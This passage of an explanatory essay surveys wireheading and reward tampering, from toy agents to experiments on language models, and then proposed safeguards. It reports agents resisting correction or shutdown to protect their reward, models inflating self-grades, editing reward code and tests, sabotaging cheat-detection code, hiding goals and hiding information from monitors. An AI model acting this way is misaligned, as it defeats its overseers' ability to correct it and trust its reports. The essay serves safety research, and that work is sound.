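Suppose the worm's designers realize that it should be collecting salt, and want to change its predictor. After the change, it would collect no food for ten days. By its current values, accepting the change is worth 0 and refusing is worth 50, so it refuses. The same numbers led it to reject wireheading. A worm that judges every change by its current values can't treat a correction differently from a corruption if both lead to less food.

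Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to fix it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, the agent may turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring if exploring lowers the utility it expects.

Turner's robot would probably also have a reason to interfere with its own training. In a footnote, he quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI system would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse. It would seize the button without wanting to press it. Byrnes likewise worries that an agent might sabotage its own credit assignment to preserve its goals. A person who refuses to try cocaine because they know it could change their motives is reasonably doing something similar.

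The indifferent agent on the grid doesn't resist corrections, but it doesn't prepare for them either. Everitt and colleagues discuss an alternative agent that tries to maximize the reward its designers intended and treats their corrections as evidence of what that reward is. On the grid, if this agent trusted the user, it would visit them as soon as possible and then collect diamonds. It has no reason to falsify the evidence, because that would leave it worse informed.

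But an agent that wants more information might interrogate the user by force. It might also ignore a correction that it wrongly considers uninformative, because its designers have to specify in advance how corrections relate to their intentions and may make mistakes. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in the learning process, so that the user can replace the process if it causes trouble.

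### Wireheading in safety

An agent whose valence is stuck at a high value can't plan. Byrnes thinks this gives some truth to the assumption that an AI system that wireheads would be useless but harmless, like someone lying on a sofa after taking drugs. However, the system can plan before it starts wireheading, so it is not necessarily harmless.

Suppose the first worm expects its designers to notice the edit and switch it off after three days. Editing immediately would then give it a total of 300. If it could first spend two days making sure nobody could switch it off, and then edit, it would get 100 on each of the remaining eight days, or 800 in total. Byrnes imagines a powerful AI system that first takes control of its surroundings or the power grid, or builds another AI system to guard it while it wireheads.

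Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion formally. They gave a reinforcement-learning agent a delusion box and let the environment alter the agent's code. The agent could use the box to give itself the maximum reward as long as its code was intact, so it only had to keep its code intact. Under their conditions, its best behavior was the same as that of an agent built only to survive.

They argue this for a special case in which the only alternative to the agent's original code is a simple program that always does the same thing. The agent can also falsify its reward without hiding anything else from itself, so unlike someone on drugs, it can watch for threats and reason about them as well as before.

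Not every wireheading agent would resist being switched off. If the worm's edited predictor gave 100 to everything, including the thought of being switched off, the worm would have no reason to prefer staying on after the edit. Everitt, Filan and colleagues also expect some wireheading agents to be indifferent to shutdown. The greater danger comes from an agent that hasn't edited itself yet and expects to lose future readings if someone stops it.

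### When the first edit isn't a choice

Current-value evaluation can stop an agent from deciding to edit its predictor, but learning can still reinforce an edit that the agent makes by accident. Suppose the second worm, which had decided to forage, sends the editing command by mistake and gets a reading of 100. Its predictor had scored a day of editing at 0. If the worm learns from the 100 as it would from any other outcome, with a learning rate of 0.1, that score rises to 10.

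The worm then plans its next ten days by the same rule as before. Foraging still scores 50, but editing now scores 100 by its current values, so it edits on purpose. Foresight can help prevent the first accident only if the worm knows which command to avoid. Turner suggests keeping the reward button away from an AI system until it understands what pressing the button would do to it, but designers can do that only with buttons they know about.

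## What do trained AI systems do when they can influence their own reward?

Researchers have given real AI systems the kind of button that Turner wants to keep out of reach. In some experiments the system could set its own reward, in others it could persuade its grader, and in others it could change the grading code. Almost all of these experiments concern the reward, since few trained systems can access their own value function. But they do test whether a system finds such a control by trial and error, and whether it then stops doing its job.

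A system that inflates its reward may do so out of habit or because reward is its goal. A habit is behavior that training reinforced because it happened to increase reward. A system with reward as its goal would look for new ways to get it when the old one stopped working, or change its behavior as soon as it learned that the grader rewarded something else.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting had two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, do a task and then grade their own work. They first prove when an agent should prefer controlling its reward to doing the task. Rewards run from 0 to 1, an action that brings a reward of 1 is always available, and honest work brings at most r on average, where r is less than 1. In every situation, cheating is then worth more than working, by at least

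1 − r

For example, let r be 0.8 and the discount factor 0.9. Cheating at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Working for one step and cheating from then on is worth at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. The difference is 0.2 whatever the discount factor, because the agent never recovers the reward it lost by working for one step.

The proof shows what the best policy is, but not that training will find it or that the agent will neglect the task. A model that grades itself can write a good summary and still give itself a 1, though its reward gives it no reason to make the summary good.

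The models had three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries by how much of their wording matched a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
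|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The correct answer or reference summary |
| Honest | Yes | The correct answer or reference summary |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the Control condition. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

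When the self-grades no longer set the reward, the inflation on film reviews and arithmetic disappeared, but on summaries it fell only to about 0.55. That may be because nothing in the Honest condition rewards honesty. If a summary scores well, training reinforces the grade that came with it, whether that was 0.3 or 1, so it does not particularly push an overconfident model toward accurate grades. Some of the gap may also be a difference in scale, because a summary can be worded in many ways and ROUGE gives even good ones scores well below 1.

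Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks, but the models may have inflated less on film reviews only because they were better at judging them. A model that always gives itself a 1 inflates its grades by exactly 1 minus its accuracy. With an accuracy of 0.05, that is 0.95. A model that judges four out of five film reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20.

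Habit is enough to explain what these models did when they could set their own reward. The grades they gave themselves varied, and training reinforced the higher ones. Once every grade is 1, none is above average, so training has nothing left to reinforce, and the model also stops learning about the task. The same thing happened to the worm when its edit became a habit. Africa and Ting didn't test whether the models would have looked for another source of reward if their grades had stopped counting as reward.

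### A need that the agent can relieve for free

A little control over reward looked less dangerous than the worm's unlimited edits. Metoyer (2026) tested something similar in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, using a reward with a fixed maximum.

The agents played two simple grid games. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. It gets a reward of up to 1 for finishing, depending on how fast it is. It also has three needs, which are to see new parts of the grid, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time, up to a maximum of 1. The agent's drive D is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 0.75. At each step, the agent gets an extra reward equal to the fall in its drive:

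D(before) − D(after)

Over a whole game, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, because the values in between cancel out. An agent therefore can't earn more than 0.75 from relieving its needs, however often it does so. Metoyer then added a button that set all three needs to zero.

The best plan is to press the button once or twice and finish the game. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each game and found that such a plan was always worth at least 1.46, while an agent that doesn't finish can't get more than 0.75. The agents abandoned the task even though doing so earned them less reward. With the button, they learned DoorKey in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, they succeeded in none of 20 runs with the button and in all 20 without it.

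In DoorKey, Metoyer also tried training with no needs at all, and charging the agent for each press:

| What the agent was given | Runs that learned DoorKey |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, no button | 20 of 20 |
| The same, with a free button | 1 of 20 |
| Button costs 0.01 per press | 3 of 20 |
| Button costs 0.1 per press | 20 of 20 |
| Button costs 1 per press | 20 of 20 |

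The needs helped the agents learn, but with a free button, agents with needs did worse than agents with only the task reward. This was also true in KeyCorridor, where agents with only the task reward succeeded in all 20 runs. The table covers only runs in which the learning algorithm rescales its estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. Without the rescaling, agents with only the task reward never learned DoorKey, so the button could not make results worse.

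In the free-button runs in the table, the agents typically pressed the button on about 6% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. Their overall behavior stayed close to random, so Metoyer prefers to say that they failed to learn the task rather than that they learned to tamper.

He suggests, but hasn't tested, that the frequent small rewards for relief may drown out the occasional reward for reaching the goal. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a full game of DoorKey, which is enough to keep its needs near zero and earn nearly all the available relief. The trained agents earned 93–96% of the maximum relief. If he is right, a control over reward can ruin an agent's performance without producing a strong habit of using it or a goal of getting reward.

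A penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button solved the problem, although the agents learned more slowly than without the button, and in 7 of the 20 runs they still pressed it at least once per game on average. Before the experiment, Metoyer had recorded a prediction that only about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed. A penalty of 0.01 was too small. In a simplified version of the game, pressing the button once is still worthwhile at that penalty, and the best plan avoids the button only when the penalty is above about 0.011.

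These results come from two small games and one learning algorithm, so the right penalty could be very different elsewhere. Still, they make it more plausible that limited control is safe if using it carries a large enough penalty, as with holding one's breath.

### Voting for one's own answers

Developers sometimes deliberately let a language model influence its own reward because they don't have the correct answers. To train a model on mathematics, they usually have it answer each problem several times and reward the correct answers. If nobody knows the correct answer, they can instead reward the answers that agree with the majority. No single answer can set the reward, but the model still influences it because it produces all the answers used to determine the majority.

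At first this works well. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers per problem. On two of three sets of problems, the model did about as well as when it was trained on correct answers. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at about double its level before training. On the third set, of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while the reward suddenly jumped. After that, the model wrote more or less random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

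*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that was asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, after deriving the right formula. Both times it got the full reward because all its answers agreed with each other.

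He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, attribute the early success to sharpening, in which training makes the model more confident in the answers it already tended to give. For example, if a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time and each round of training doubles the odds of that answer, its share rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%.

Sharpening can raise accuracy without teaching the model any new mathematics. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer 60% of the time on each of ten problems, and that answer is right for seven of them. If its only other answer to the remaining three is the right one, its average accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. After sharpening, it always gives its preferred answer, so its accuracy rises to 70%. He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the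 reward. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse on only three problems, and on the other 22 it just became more confident.

Sharpening explains why accuracy rises as long as the model's confidence is a good guide to correctness, but not why a model would start giving the same answer to everything. He et al. found that a model trained for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, but with 512 or more, its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training on the full set of about 17,000 problems led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

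### Why more problems make it worse

Ding (2026) offers an explanation in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. Some of a model's parameters mainly affect its answer to one problem, while others affect all its answers, for example by making 0 more likely. With N problems, each gets only 1/N of the training, so the model takes N times as long to settle on a separate answer to each. But every problem trains the shared parameters, so these change at the same speed however many problems there are. A slight general preference for 0 changes the outcome of some votes, and those votes then reinforce the preference. With more problems, the preference has longer to grow before the separate answers settle.

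In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers and the model votes three times. Collapse begins when the number of problems reaches roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² ln(F*/F))

Here λ (lambda) is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer. If the model initially gives its favorite answer to each problem with probability p, then F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is how strongly training pushes it towards that answer, and F* is F's maximum value, about 0.096. With λ = 0.1, collapse begins at about 370 problems if p = 60% and about 1,900 if p = 70%. If p is above about 79%, a small shared preference shrinks, and no number of problems leads to collapse.

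Ding also trained a small neural network this way. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But the theory did no better at predicting which networks would collapse than a rule that always predicted collapse. Rewarding the network for varied answers stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but it then collapsed in another way and its accuracy still suffered.

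Besides using majority voting, developers can train a model on its own judgment by rewarding it for being confident. This is probably the closest that language model training comes to letting the worm edit its predictor, since a model's confidence is a kind of prediction that it is right. The results depend on how confidence is measured. He et al. found that rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because a model can be nearly certain of the next word when repeating itself.

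In all these cases, the model can influence its reward only through its answers, and training reinforces whatever makes its answers agree with each other or makes the model more certain. The model learns this habit from many problems at once, without needing to know how its reward works.

### Flattery and edited code

A model graded by another model may learn to influence the grader. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a language model to predict what a computer environment would show next, with another model as the judge. The model could learn to insert praise for its own prediction, which raised the score without improving the prediction. The developers responded by basing part of the reward on fixed rules that praise couldn't influence. Inserting praise also looks like a habit, since a phrase that happens to raise the score is enough to start it.

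In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that had learned to flatter would go on to tamper with its reward without being trained to. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, from agreeing with a user's politics to editing a checklist so that unfinished work appeared finished. They then gave it a task it hadn't been trained on, with access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. It altered the reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also changed the tests that might have revealed what it had done. A model that hadn't been trained on the series never altered its reward in 100,000 attempts.

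The model had never been rewarded for editing this code, so the tampering must have carried over from what it learned on the easier tasks. But a model trying to maximize its reward would presumably have tampered more often than once in 730 attempts. Training it not to cheat on the easier tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

Those tasks were artificial, but a later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), used coding tasks from the company's real training of its Claude models. The researchers first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, such as making a test program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass. They then trained it on tasks where they knew such cheating would work.

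Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that had never been rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide those goals.

Learning to cheat also led to other misbehavior, but it didn't obviously produce a desire for reward. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior didn't develop. The same acts earned the same rewards in both cases, so what the model learned apparently depended on how it interpreted those acts. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens the thoughts that lead to it.

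### Testing for a goal

A model may cheat to get reward or out of habit, and the cheating looks the same either way. To distinguish the two, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changes what a model believes about its grader and observes what it does. The paper counts a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on these beliefs.

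The researchers used saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from early and late in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They created two sets of documents, made up of thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts, and trained copies of the model to predict the text, much as developers first train a language model. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while another learned the reverse. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

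Each copy then did a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The early version broke its promise less often than usual with either belief, perhaps because both sets of documents contained so much about honesty, but that doesn't explain the difference between the two columns.

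Højmark and colleagues also tested coding style, such as whether the model uses single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly sided with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership during training, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

It was important that the documents set the grader's opinion against someone else's, because if they gave only one opinion, a model that followed the grader might just have been guessing what its users would like. In preliminary tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The final method correctly identified whom three other models had learned to please, at least on short programming tasks.

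Habit can't easily explain these results, because the documents changed the model's beliefs without rewarding it for anything, and its behavior still changed. A new belief can have this effect only if it concerns something the model already values. By the end of its training, o3 apparently placed some independent value on whatever the grader rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training by reward leaves a model caring only about its tasks.

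The documents stated plainly what OpenAI's leadership wanted, and the late version of the model often sided with the grader even when its reasoning acknowledged the conflict. This counts against the more innocent explanation that the model takes the grader's preferences as the best evidence of what the task requires.

Learning to cheat seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested the model gpt-oss-120b and a version of it that someone else had trained to cheat on tests. Switching the grader's preference changed the original model's behavior by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

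### Signs in newer models

The versions of o3 in these tests were never released, but more recent models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues report that while Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of its internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, weakening its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward, so the representation was contributing to the reward. Another Claude model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would have looked suspicious.

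Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

Reasoning about graders may be much rarer in everyday use. According to OpenAI figures quoted in the discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from the company's internal coding work and about 0.03% of replies sampled from ChatGPT traffic. One participant in the discussion suspects the rates would have been higher for models from around the time of o3. The figures include only what models write in their reasoning, so they would miss cases like the silent ones in Claude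 Opus 4.8.

### Reward as an end or a means

A model can seek reward for its own sake, or because a high score serves some other purpose, such as preventing its developers from changing it. Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish between these motives. The difference matters when nobody is grading, because a model that wants only reward might have nothing in particular to aim for, while one with another purpose would be free to pursue it.

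In the toy environment, the model is told which number to write and given a hint that a different answer will be rewarded. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the one OpenAI released. It sometimes did so even after being told that this would be misaligned, and even when the hint was in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. When the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning if it used the hint, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

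One commenter argues that such a blatant response suggests the model just wants reward in the current task, because a model with a secret long-term plan would avoid giving itself away over something so trivial. A researcher who studied o3 replies that the model often seemed to think it wouldn't be caught, or that its developers intended it to use the hint. The researcher adds that a model with some further goal might learn to seek reward as a habit that serves that goal, without thinking about the goal each time, because going straight for the reward works so well in training.

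The usual way to settle this would be to test whether the model is honest about its motives, but almost any question about reward led it to reason at length about what the questioner wanted it to think. OpenAI reports that by the end of this training, it was sometimes hard to tell even whether the model believed it was in training or being tested.

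## How can designers keep a reward predictor out of an agent's reach?

Designers can try to stop an agent from wireheading without knowing whether it wants reward or just has a habit of cheating, but they have to consider all four routes: editing the predictor, feeding it misleading inputs, tampering with the ground-truth signal and interfering with the updates. Each safeguard that researchers have proposed closes only some of these routes.

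### Putting the grader somewhere else

The simplest safeguard is to run the reward predictor where the agent can't reach it and freeze its parameters while the agent trains. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a computer security problem and points out that much of reinforcement learning already solves it. A simulator keeps the reward separate from the simulated world, and the computers that calculate a robot's reward are often far from the robot.

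An agent can't edit a grader like this, and the grader has no updates to interfere with. The agent can still show the grader something misleading, and it may also be able to change the score on its way back unless the designers secure the connection that carries it.

It is harder to isolate the grader from the agent when the task requires them to interact. A robot that stacks boxes doesn't need to interact with the person who rates its work, but a personal assistant has to talk to that person all day. Kumar and colleagues imagine an assistant that encourages its user to play addictive games because this makes the user's wishes easier to predict and satisfy. Securing the rating system would not prevent this, because the user's high ratings would be sincere.

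The size of the agent's actions also matters. The worm had almost no chance of finding an edit that took ten particular commands in a row, but Kumar and colleagues note that an agent with higher-level actions can set off a long sequence of small steps with a single choice. If an assistant can tell another program to "make the tests pass," the program might rewrite the tests on the first attempt.

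Byrnes warns that AI systems may be able to change their own predictors more easily than people can. An AI system's predictor settings are numbers stored on a computer, and a system that could hack into that computer could set them to anything. So besides leaving out the connection between the planner and the predictor, as evolution may have done, the designer has to make sure that nothing the agent does in the outside world, such as running a program, can change those numbers.

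Another option is to hide the reward. One commenter on Byrnes's series suggests leaving it out of the inputs to the AI system's world model, so that the system never forms a concept of its reward and can't come to want it. The commenter wouldn't rely on this, because it stops working if the system starts looking through its own memory. A system might also infer that something is grading it, as Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have done in some episodes where nobody had mentioned grading. Hiding the reward also doesn't stop a system from learning to tamper out of habit, as the worm did when it learned to edit its predictor without any concept of reward.

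### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

If designers can't put the feedback out of reach, they can try to make tampering with it pointless. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the agent pick two actions at every step, independently and by the same rule. It carries out one and asks its supervisor about the other. The agent learns only from the supervisor's approval score, which takes long-term consequences into account.

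Suppose a robot can either work, which its supervisor scores at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor scores at 0. Tampering adds 10 to the score the robot receives at that step.

| Action the robot takes | Action it asks about | Score it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

In ordinary training, the robot always gets feedback on the action it took, so only the first and last rows occur, and tampering scores 10 while work scores 1. With decoupling, all four rows occur. If the robot tampers half the time, asking about work brings an average score of 6 and asking about tampering brings 5. Work stays ahead by 1 however often the robot tampers, because tampering adds 10 to the score whichever action is asked about.

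In one version of the method, each step changes the robot's parameters by

α(f + c) ∇log π(k)

Here k is the action the robot asked about, f is the supervisor's true score for it, c is whatever tampering added to that score, and α is the learning rate. The last term, ∇log π(k), is the direction the parameters have to move to make k more likely. This term averages to zero over all the actions the robot might have asked about, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. Since c doesn't depend on k, it doesn't change the average update.

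Tampering can still have a large effect on any single step. If it added 1,000 instead of 10, work would still be ahead by 1, but the robot would need far more trials to learn this.

### Apples and blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The agent gets its feedback from two blocks on the floor. The distance between them represents its current score, so the agent can change its score by pushing a block. Moving one block corrupts the feedback for a moment, and moving the other corrupts it for the rest of the episode.

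Small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple behind a door was worth 10 and ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent read was ever wrong by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Reward actually earned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, shown by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
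| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward, sent through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates a value for each action, while policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients did no worse.

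Decoupling cut tampering by more than half with both learning methods. But among the Q-learning agents, most of the drop from 78% came from replacing reward with approval, before any decoupling. The agents that learned from approval of the action taken mostly collected apples, and grabbed a block only if they happened to be near one. They learned to pick the action with the best immediate score, so they had no reason to cross the room for a block. Uesato and colleagues caution that this result depends on the task, because the blocks could have been next to the apples.

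The approval scores were also better than a person's would be, because they came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure access to the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never carried out by imagining what would have happened next. Each result averages only two training runs, though the runs differed little for most agents.

The mathematical guarantee requires tampering to raise all scores equally. A robot that talks its supervisor into liking one particular plan, for example, would raise only that plan's score. Suppose tampering added 10 only when the robot asked about tampering. Asking about work would then always score 1, while asking about tampering would score an average of 10 times the share of steps on which the robot tampers. If the robot tampers on 5% of steps, that average is 0.5, so training favors work. At 20%, the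 average is 2, and training makes the robot tamper even more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work if this kind of tampering is rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

Decoupling therefore removes the reward for tampering with the ground-truth signal, but it doesn't physically prevent the tampering. If an accident replaced every score with the same number, the agent would learn nothing from the feedback, even with decoupling. Decoupling also wouldn't stop a program from rewriting its own predictor directly if it could.

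### Rewarding one step at a time

The agents that ignored distant blocks suggest another safeguard, which is to stop training from rewarding long schemes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this into a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. With MONA, the agent ignores later rewards and chooses the action that maximizes only

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only the steps that look useful to the overseer.

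This would have kept the worm's accident from becoming a habit. The worm's error of 85 came from γV(s′), the edited estimate for the next moment, which MONA in effect removes by setting γ to 0. If an overseer saw no use in the internal command and gave it a 0, the error would be 0 − 5 = −5, and the worm would become less likely to repeat the command. An edit to the estimate for the current action could still mislead the worm until the next approval score corrected it.

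In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid gets 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes one block in front of the camera, it can get points for both. If the honest solution takes 10 steps and the trick takes 25, they earn 0.90 and 1.75 points respectively, so an agent that looks far enough ahead learns the trick. An agent trained with MONA doesn't, because pushing a block towards the camera earns nothing immediately and the overseer has no reason to approve of it. This works even if the overseer doesn't know the trick exists.

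The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, often with the same answer for every test, and then a program that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on held-out tests. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

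In the last experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hardly ever triggered a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality, but it had learned to hide the information in its tone. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply, while the score of a model trained with MONA barely changed.

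The researchers think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide things. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information.

MONA works against schemes on any of the four routes if the early steps lead to reward only later. It does not address one-step tricks. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also still gains from misleading the overseer about its current action.

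### What short-sighted training costs

An overseer can approve only of plans that look good to them. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have taught AlphaGo the move it played against Lee Sedol in 2016 that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They prove that MONA finds the best possible behavior if the overseer's estimates are perfect, and does at least as well as an expert if the estimates correctly predict how the expert would do from each situation. So an agent trained with MONA can surpass its overseer, but ordinary training will usually earn more reward. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice and fix most reward hacking.

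Byrnes is more pessimistic, arguing in *New version of Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that an AI system with no preferences about the future wouldn't achieve much, and that a less careful company would soon build one that did. MONA partly addresses this, because its agents get their foresight from the overseer. Whether that is enough depends on how much easier it is to recognize a good step than to think of one. It may be much easier when the task is writing tests, but an overseer who could reliably score every step of founding a company would already know most of what the agent was supposed to work out.

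The overseer must also not base its approval on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each rewritten loan application by having a frozen model make the decision and checking whether it was right. Because the frozen model picked up on nationality hidden in the tone, the agent soon learned to hide it there again, which MONA was supposed to prevent.

### Why a locked predictor can still be fooled

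Even if designers put the predictor completely out of the agent's reach, the agent can still influence what the predictor sees and may learn to fool it. Uesato and colleagues, for example, trained a neural network to detect tampering with the blocks. When tested on an agent it hadn't seen before, the detector caught every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the detector was more than 50% sure. The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector. It had learned to go back and forth between the two blocks, moving each one a little at a time.

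A reward model can fail in the same way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" and trained smaller ones to predict its preferences. They then optimized a language model's answers to score well on a small reward model and checked them with the gold standard. As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold standard's score rose at first and then fell.

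One way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. The distance from the original model's behavior, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence, is then

ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of this distance, the gold score follows the curve

R = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the reward model. For illustration, let a be 1 and b be 0.25. Choosing the best of about 150 answers gives a d of 2 and a gold score of 1, which is the peak. Choosing the best of 22,000 gives a d of 3 and a gold score of only 0.75. Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, but it also rises and then falls.

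Ordinary random errors in the reward model wouldn't make the gold scores fall. Suppose the errors and the true quality of the answers are unrelated, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. We should then expect an answer that scores 4 points above average to really be 2 points above, and one that scores 6 points above to really be 3. The score exaggerates quality, but a higher score still predicts a better answer. Since the gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have followed another pattern. For example, they might be larger for the strange answers that only heavy optimization produces.

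*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about a reward model that is always wrong by the same amount. This error does no more harm than adding 20 to the worm's values for both foraging and resting. Errors matter if they favor what optimization produces. The paper also describes a prompt change that raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started to imitate the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

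A more capable agent may not be better at finding a reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues compared two language models, one five times the size of the other, and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the original behavior. This is mildly reassuring, but neither model could plan or run programs, and both are very small by current standards.

More training data does help, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the improvement that a given amount of data can support. In their simplified model, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

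σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons people have made between pairs of answers, p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, σ is how much the true rewards vary, and K is how far the designers let the model move from its original behavior. If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ and a million allow at most 4.5σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only about a third. With 10,000 comparisons, raising K above about 5.3 doesn't raise the limit further and gives the model more room to exploit errors.

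Aouad and colleagues tested the general form of this law with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Both this study and the earlier one used another model's scores as the truth, so neither could detect a mistake that the gold standard shared with the models trained on it.

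### Correction or protection

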